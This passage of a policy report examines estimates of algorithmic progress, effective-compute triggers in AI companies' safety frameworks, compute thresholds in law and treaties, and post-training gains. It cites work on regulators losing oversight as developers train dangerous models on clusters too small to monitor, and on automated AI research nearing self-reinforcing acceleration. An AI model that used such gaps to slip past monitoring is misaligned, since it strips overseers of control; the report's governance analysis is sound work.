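Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depends on scale, the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. The Kaplan rule, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, put most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow together, a rule named after their Chinchilla model. At large scale, the Kaplan rule leaves a model with far too little data. Gundlach and colleagues did not measure the value of the switch by experiment. They assumed the Chinchilla rule was correct and calculated how much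 compute the Kaplan rule would waste.

Extended to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the account looks like this:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (under the Kaplan rule) | 352-fold |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold |
| **Product** | **about 3,360-fold** |

Because gains multiply, logarithms give the fairest way to divide the credit. The two scale-dependent changes together provide a gain of about 1,300-fold, which is 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. Ho and colleagues had allowed it only a constant gain of about 7.2-fold, or some 20% of their total. Better data and many small innovations might account for the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

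If this account is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions comes from one invention whose benefit grows with compute budgets. Small developers would then have benefited much less than large ones. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over a decade.

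### How far the small experiments reach

The largest transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the shortcut formula. Reaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extending a fitted line to about 65,000 times more compute, so a small error in slope becomes a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, so the experiments can't show whether the tested changes explain all of that progress or only a small part of it.

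The LSTM's exponent is the weakest input. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and had mostly abandoned LSTMs by then, so better tuning might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gap. The share attributed to the Chinchilla rule rests on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's advice. The constant 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models comes from the literature, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites newer estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, both rising with scale, which would make scale dependence even more important.

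The general finding is more robust than the 3,360 figure. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the measured progress in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, and Ho and colleagues had already warned that some innovations might do little for small models.

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han varied the training data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public text dataset, then trained combinations of the two from scratch at budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts aren't comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, while switching recipes between the same years gave a 3.7-fold gain.

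Changing both data and algorithms gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. Over six years that compounds to about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7). Gains from data therefore seem to overlap with other gains, as those from model components do. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare, while some changes to model design may matter more. If so, the split between data and algorithms could be quite different at the frontier.

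### Current estimates of the yearly rate

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 run from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. It assumes that ability rises by a fixed amount, k, for each unit of log compute, and attributes any further rise over time to better methods. Its central estimate is that better methods are equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute each year. Estimating k requires models of different sizes built with the same methods, and there was enough data for only three families, all from Meta. The original Llama models imply a rate of fivefold a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

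Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models to separate progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the two periods.

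The highest estimates come from tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a fixed level of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits a line through these record lows at each level and averages the slopes, which gives a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing model, which matters if the worry is about dangerous abilities spreading. However, the estimate is sensitive to starting models that used compute inefficiently. In a comment on the LessWrong version, a reader objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. In an extreme example of the same problem from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after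 Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If taken literally, that implies a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

After reviewing these and other studies in February 2026, Ho estimated progress at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. His estimate is a judgement and includes post-training, which most of the studies capture poorly. One reason he gives to doubt it is that a tenfold yearly rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs don't look that different. A more direct comparison, between GPT-3 and an open OpenAI model that took about the same training compute, gives twofold to fivefold a year.

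| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a fixed ability | – | 16–60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from small experiments | 2.1-fold | – |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 3.5-fold (converted) | – |
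| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2–50 |
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes at up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 |

The range in the last row is narrow because it comes from careful measurement at one small scale, so it provides little evidence about frontier models. Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one concerns pre-training loss, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of running models. The 2-fold to 6-fold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a single 2024 study.

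The disagreement had not narrowed by late October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) again found existing estimates an order of magnitude apart. Threefold a year is a defensible central value for pre-training, but a calculation that uses it should also show the results for 1.5-fold and tenfold. With raw training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year at the low rate, 15-fold at the central rate and 50-fold at the high rate.

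The rate also determines how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering a threshold to catch equally capable models, and that developers could eventually train dangerous ones on clusters too small to monitor. At threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in the reference year needs about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and at tenfold it needs 10^24.

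Forethought is less pessimistic about limits on the size of training runs. If most gains appear only at large scale, methods improve more slowly for anyone who has to stay below a cap. Using an earlier version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought puts the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency at about 7 months when compute grows along its historical path and about 13 months when it stays at 10^18 FLOP. This argument supports a limit that stops compute from growing. It gives weaker support to a reporting threshold, because developers can keep scaling past it and because even the slower rate halves the compute needed for a given ability in little more than a year.

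### When two figures are comparable

An effective-compute figure is meaningful only if the reference method is stated. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary dense transformers. In their reconstruction, the model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP has an effective compute of 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP relative to a dense transformer and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP relative to an LSTM. If a law applied the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to effective compute without naming a reference method, this model could be far below the threshold or at about four times the threshold, depending on the reference chosen.

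The figure should also be reported with the scale at which it was measured. Applying a gain of 7.9 measured on small models to a large one would understate the large model's effective compute if the gain grows with size, and overstate it if the gain shrinks. The gain from filtering data is one that shrinks. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at small compute budgets but does harm at large enough ones.

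The estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on the task. Mertens and colleagues found 11-fold shared progress on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro over the same period. The performance threshold can matter even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that in image recognition, the estimated pace varies by about a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a difficult one, because early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach the difficult one.

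An industry-wide multiplier is a poor substitute for measurement because efficiency varies so much between developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some companies use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, mainly among smaller models. Even within a company, and after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Multiplying every developer's raw compute by three for each passing year would miss these differences, because it would rank models released on the same day exactly as raw compute does.

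Some of the apparent efficiency comes from the counting rules. Mertens and colleagues use the shortcut formula, which leaves out teacher models and synthetic data generation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the count omits the teacher, distillation looks like a thirtyfold improvement in method. But the developer can't apply that multiplier to its largest model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability and doesn't produce a model better than any teacher available. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

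The term "effective compute" has more than one meaning. Anthropic has used a definition based on performance. Tadepalli uses the term to mean the amount of research labour that AI models can supply when they run on a given stock of chips, measured in equivalent human researchers. This is a measure of inference, so it can't be compared with a figure for training.

Two developers could make their figures comparable by using the same reference method, the same tests and the same rule for counting raw compute, and by publishing the curves behind the multiplier. They would still have to extrapolate, because confirming a ninefold gain for a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would require training a model with the outdated reference method using 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. That would cost about $1.9 billion at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations.

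## Effective compute and raw compute as triggers for safety duties

Effective compute is hard to compare between developers but easier to compare between one developer's new model and its last one, because the developer has the training records for both and can use the older model's recipe as the reference method. AI companies have mainly used effective compute this way, to decide when a model has improved enough to need new safety tests. Laws use raw training compute, which a legislature can define without choosing a reference method.

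### How much improvement before a retest

In 2023 and 2024, three companies adopted rules for retesting models as effective compute grew. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

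The multiplier limits how much ability can build up between tests. How long that takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the low, central and high growth rates from the previous section, the intervals in months are:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold | Fourfold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold | 4.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| 15-fold | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 50-fold | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

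These are averages. A developer that trains one very large model a year could pass several multiples in a single run, so it matters whether the rule applies during training. The table also assumes that all three companies measured effective compute in the same way. If one used coding tests and another used general text, OpenAI's twofold rule might not have been stricter in practice than Anthropic's fourfold one.

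### How Anthropic's rule worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the fullest account of such a rule. The company made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be tested comprehensively. A model met this standard if it had four times the effective compute, or if there had been six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order tests at any time.

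Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times as much training compute. Suppose the baseline model took 10^25 FLOP to train. A new model takes 2 × 10^25, but better data lets it perform as well as the baseline recipe would at 4.4 × 10^25. K is 4.4, so the model needs comprehensive tests even though its raw compute only doubled. If a different model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and only matched the baseline recipe at 3.5 × 10^25, K would be 3.5 and the rule wouldn't apply.

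Anthropic measured K from the last comprehensively tested model, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger the tests. If three successive models were each 1.8 times better than the one before, their K values would be 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8, and the third would trigger the tests. The European Commission's one-third rule for modified models lacks this feature.

Anthropic planned to measure performance on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. The choice of weights could determine whether a model reaches the fourfold trigger. For example, if a model had an eightfold gain in coding and a twofold gain in science, and the company averaged the logarithms of the gains, equal weights would give exactly fourfold. A 70% weight on science would give 3.0-fold, which is below the trigger, and a 70% weight on coding would give 5.3-fold. Anthropic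 called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace effective compute with a similar metric.

Once a model met either condition, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Staff had to map the likely routes to harm and test versions of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to estimate informally how much further training might improve the model before the next round of tests. If they couldn't show that the model was well below a capability threshold, the company would treat it as having crossed that threshold and apply stronger protections, known as ASL-3, against misuse and theft.

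Effective compute could also stop a training run, a much stronger consequence than an extra round of tests. If one model required ASL-3 security and the company hadn't implemented it, the company would not train another with "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. Staff would compare the two models during pre-training and pause training if the new model matched the old one.

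### Why the rule needed a calendar

Anthropic included the six-month condition because it had no metric for improvements made after pre-training. Its definition of effective compute covered pretrained models, so it didn't count better prompts, new tools or further fine-tuning. The company used elapsed time instead, and said in a footnote that it would prefer a single measure covering both pre-training and later improvements.

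A fixed interval is a crude substitute. If post-training methods start to improve twice as fast, the six-month rule will allow twice as much untested improvement. Anthropic had also lengthened the interval from three months in October 2024, having found that the shorter one pushed teams to run frequent tests when they needed time to improve them. Anthropic (2026) admits in notes on its policy page that it finished one round of testing three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

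The same 2024 revision dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the danger level. Tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. This uncertainty is a serious weakness in any rule based on multiples of effective compute, because a fourfold interval is safe only if a model that passes today's tests would remain below the danger level after fourfold scaling. Anthropic could measure the interval but couldn't reliably estimate how far a model was from the danger level.

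### A capability test in units of compute

To find K, Anthropic had to test a fully or partly trained model and find where the baseline's scaling curve reached the same performance. So K is a test result converted into compute. The conversion is useful because a ten-point gain on a test may be easy at one level and very hard at another, while a fourfold increase in compute is a similar step at any scale. It also lets a developer compare progress from better methods with progress from more chips.

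But most of the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler found in compute depend on counting operations. A developer knows how many operations it plans to use before a run starts. It can forecast K from smaller runs, but it can't measure the actual value until it has at least a partly trained model to test. The rule for pausing training dealt with this by relying on measurements during pre-training, which come earlier than tests of a finished model but later than approval of a training plan.

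Effective compute is also harder for outsiders to check. Their best check on raw compute is a cloud company's billing records, which put a ceiling on it but can't be used to work out K. An auditor would also need the datasets, the weight given to each, the new model's results and the baseline's scaling curve, most of which are commercial secrets. This may be acceptable for a company's internal rule, but with a legal trigger the developer would both define the measure and apply it to its own model.

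### What replaced the multipliers

All three companies have since dropped these compute triggers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced the sixfold interval with regular tests of its most powerful models and of any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. OpenAI's second *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tied testing to the planned release of a frontier model, a substantially more capable agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), or a significant change in how people can use an existing model. It also covered distilled models and small updates that turned out unexpectedly capable, which a count of training operations could easily miss.

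Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an additional analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

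A judgement can take in what the old metric left out, including post-training, new tools and what employees see when they use a model. Anthropic had already found its capability thresholds hard to test against. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model couldn't fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling out that ability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A precise fourfold trigger wouldn't have helped much with that problem, since it determined only when to test.

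The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken the rule. A company that measures a fivefold increase and skips the tests has plainly violated a fourfold rule, whereas outsiders have no definite standard for checking a company's decision that a model is better but not significantly better. Regular risk reports reduce this problem because they cover released models whether or not anyone thinks a new one is special, but up to six months can pass between reports.

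### Effective scale-up and doubled progress

Version 3.4 keeps effective compute as a way to explain how fast AI is improving. One of the policy's capability thresholds concerns automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling caused only by hiring or chip purchases doesn't qualify.

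Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Gains in effective compute multiply, so the yearly figure has to be squared. Anthropic's example starts with a threefold increase in training compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold effective scale-up

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold effective scale-up

If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 81/3 = 27-fold in that year, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (27 = 3^3). Automated research therefore has to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of overall progress. At the previous section's central rates, with compute growing fivefold and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold in a normal year and 225-fold in a year at double the pace. Algorithms would then have to improve 225/5 = 45-fold in that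 year, which is roughly three and a half years of normal algorithmic progress.

The threshold depends heavily on what rate of progress counts as normal. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold based on average progress between 2018 and 2024, which Anthropic put at about 35-fold a year. Two years' progress in one therefore meant a scale-up of roughly 1,000-fold, compared with 81-fold in the newer version, though the newer figure is only an illustration. Anthropic has also clarified that it means doubled progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would be easier than doubling progress, because progress also depends on experiments, which have to wait for chips.

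Version 3.4 also clarifies the threshold in a way that makes it harder to reach. If AI assistance only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress, the threshold is not met, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic draws the line here because it wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which steady progress is not a sign of. The company admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

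### METR's assessment of the pace

The best outside evidence on whether Anthropic has reached that point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal test scores, training data and staffing records between 12 August and 29 October, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

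The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including models from other companies lowers METR's estimate to 1.4.

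These ratios can be turned into effective scale-up if the index rises by the same amount for each multiplication of effective compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed for their benchmark scale. With Anthropic's example of a 9-fold normal year, a ratio of r gives 9^r:

| Measured acceleration | Implied effective scale-up in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest method) | 11-fold |
| 1.4 (including other companies) | 22-fold |
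| 1.9 (main estimate) | 65-fold |
| 2.0 (Anthropic's threshold) | 81-fold |
| 2.9 (highest method) | 585-fold |

METR didn't make this conversion, and the assumption behind it may fail. Still, the conversion shows that the index does little to determine the equivalent increase in compute, since estimates from reasonable methods differ by a factor of more than 50.

METR more confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. A regulator who watched only raw compute would therefore have missed it. METR attributed about 80% of the October speed-up to AI assistance but had no decisive evidence, and it thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. In informal polls, they put the boost to their own work at around 12-fold on average, but METR gave those answers little weight.

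The 1.9 estimate may be too high, because Anthropic's earlier progress was relatively slow, which makes any later increase look larger, and because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included newer internal models. Based on released models alone, the rise could still be a single jump, but the unreleased ones make a lasting change more likely. METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

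Anthropic's position changed quickly. According to Brinsa, its public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning.

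In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current ones.

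The words "observe or expect" allow a company to rely on an expected doubling, which is probably sounder than relying on an observed one. The published measurements neither establish nor rule out an observed doubling. An expected doubling needs less proof and gives the company time to act, which is the purpose of an early warning. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than an index.

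Under version 3.4, once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an external review of any risk report that covers it and has significant redactions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, it must also delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it must delay as needed until its own efforts to reduce risk at least match theirs. The policy requires no delay in other cases, though the company can always choose to delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

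### Raw compute in law

A court can't easily enforce a word like "significantly", and a government would struggle to measure K, so the main laws on frontier models start from a set number of operations.

| Rule | Level of training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, presumed to pose systemic risk | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | In effect since January 2026 |
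| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |

President Biden's executive order came first, in October 2023. It required developers to give the federal government their safety-test results and details of how they protected a model from theft. Its compute thresholds were to apply only until the Department of Commerce set better criteria. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025, before the department had done so. Both state laws later adopted the order's 10^26 figure.

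EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

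When notifying the Commission, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply, and the provider can request a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users. The Commission can therefore cover a capable distilled model that falls below the compute threshold, but only if someone notices the model first.

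The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023 but would be far behind it in 2026, so its provider has a better argument for an exemption each year even though its compute is the same. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

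California has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation procedures. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. State officials can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it.

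New York's legislature originally passed a different test, which combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of $100 million and also covered any model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The distillation clause would have partly closed the gap that Casper and colleagues identified in the Commission's counting rules. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments, including the $500 million revenue test, that brought it much closer to California's law. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's, and a repeat violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million.

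The revenue tests exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. The compute threshold also does this, but less well as chips become cheaper. However, the revenue tests will also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

### Limits proposed for treaties

Proposals for international agreements instead use compute as a limit that developers may not cross, though they disagree widely about where to set it. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a limit on how fast a system may run.

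The two caps differ by a factor of 1,000. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under the first and could be about 300 times larger under the second. Much of the gap comes from different aims. MIRI's researchers want to stop progress towards superintelligence with a wide margin for error, so they set the cap below models that already exist. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise allow more capable models to be trained under the same cap. Aguirre's cap allows models larger than those of early 2025 but is meant to stop the next few steps beyond them.

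### Fixed and moving thresholds

A reporting threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26 (both 90% intervals), with each year adding more models than the one before. They also considered a threshold relative to the frontier, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this threshold would capture a stable 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

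A regulator with a small staff would prefer to oversee 15 models rather than 300. But over time, the two rules cover very different levels of ability. Suppose the largest run in the first year takes 10^26 FLOP, so that both thresholds begin at 10^25, and that each year frontier training compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold. For comparison, a third rule could lower the threshold to keep the same level of ability covered.

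| Rule | Threshold after three years | Effective compute of a model at the threshold, in starting-year FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of operations | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^28 |
| Fixed ability | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 |

Under the fixed rule, a model that just reaches the threshold after three years has 27 times the effective compute of one that just reached it at the start, and is more capable than the best model of the starting year. The capability at which the rule begins to apply therefore rises each year, and models with the ability that first worried legislators fall below the threshold.

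The frontier-relative rule lets through much more. After three years, a developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute of the starting year's largest model, and remain below the threshold. With methods 27 times better, the new model would have 270 times the effective compute of the earlier one. If the earlier model could help someone make a biological weapon, the new one very probably could too, and its developer would have no duty to report it. These figures assume that growth continues at recent rates. Slower growth would narrow the gap but wouldn't close it as long as the frontier kept advancing.

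The better rule depends on which danger it is meant to catch. A model that can help with a known pathogen is dangerous once it reaches a certain level of ability, regardless of what the best model can do. Catching such models calls for a threshold that falls over time, even though the number of covered models will then grow faster than Kumar and Manning forecast. New abilities will most likely appear first in the largest models, so a rule that follows the frontier is a sensible way to find them. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities fits this second purpose, but its fixed compute threshold serves neither purpose especially well.

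Frontier-relative rules also have practical problems. Developers often keep their compute secret, and outside estimates can be off by a factor of several, so a company might not know whether it is covered. A single very large run can also exempt other developers' new models. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and four rivals have used 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, all five are covered. When one company trains a model with 6 × 10^27, the threshold rises to a tenth of that, 6 × 10^26. New models trained with as much compute as the rivals' are then exempt, though they would be no less capable than before.

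A law could use both kinds of threshold, with different duties for each. Every developer with a model above a fixed or falling level would file a short notice, and those near the frontier would also have to run expensive tests. With 300 models above 10^25 FLOP, the notices would need to be easy for developers to write and quick for officials to read. The EU attaches all its systemic-risk duties to the fixed threshold and considers exceptions case by case, so it will have to either raise the threshold or judge many requests for exemption.

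## Capability gained after or outside the main training run

Fixed and moving thresholds both use training compute to estimate what a model can do. But developers now have several ways to make a model more capable that barely change its measured training compute, and users can improve a finished model's capability further by giving it more time or better tools.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

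Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced large gains in two early cases. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. GPT-4o scored 48% and 50% on the same tests. In the joint article with Google DeepMind writers, Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

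The o1 comparison probably overstates the gain from training, because o1 also thinks for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. For a similar pair of Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about ten times, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, each equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in compute. That split is doubtful, because the newer Claude wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even with extended thinking switched off, and Anthropic may have changed more than the reasoning training.

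By 2026, developers varied widely in how much compute they used for later training. The coding software company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used more compute on post-training than had gone into pre-training the base model. For Composer 1.5's successor, the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, nearly six times as much as the base model took. That share appears to include some further pre-training on code. Both models would easily exceed the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models.

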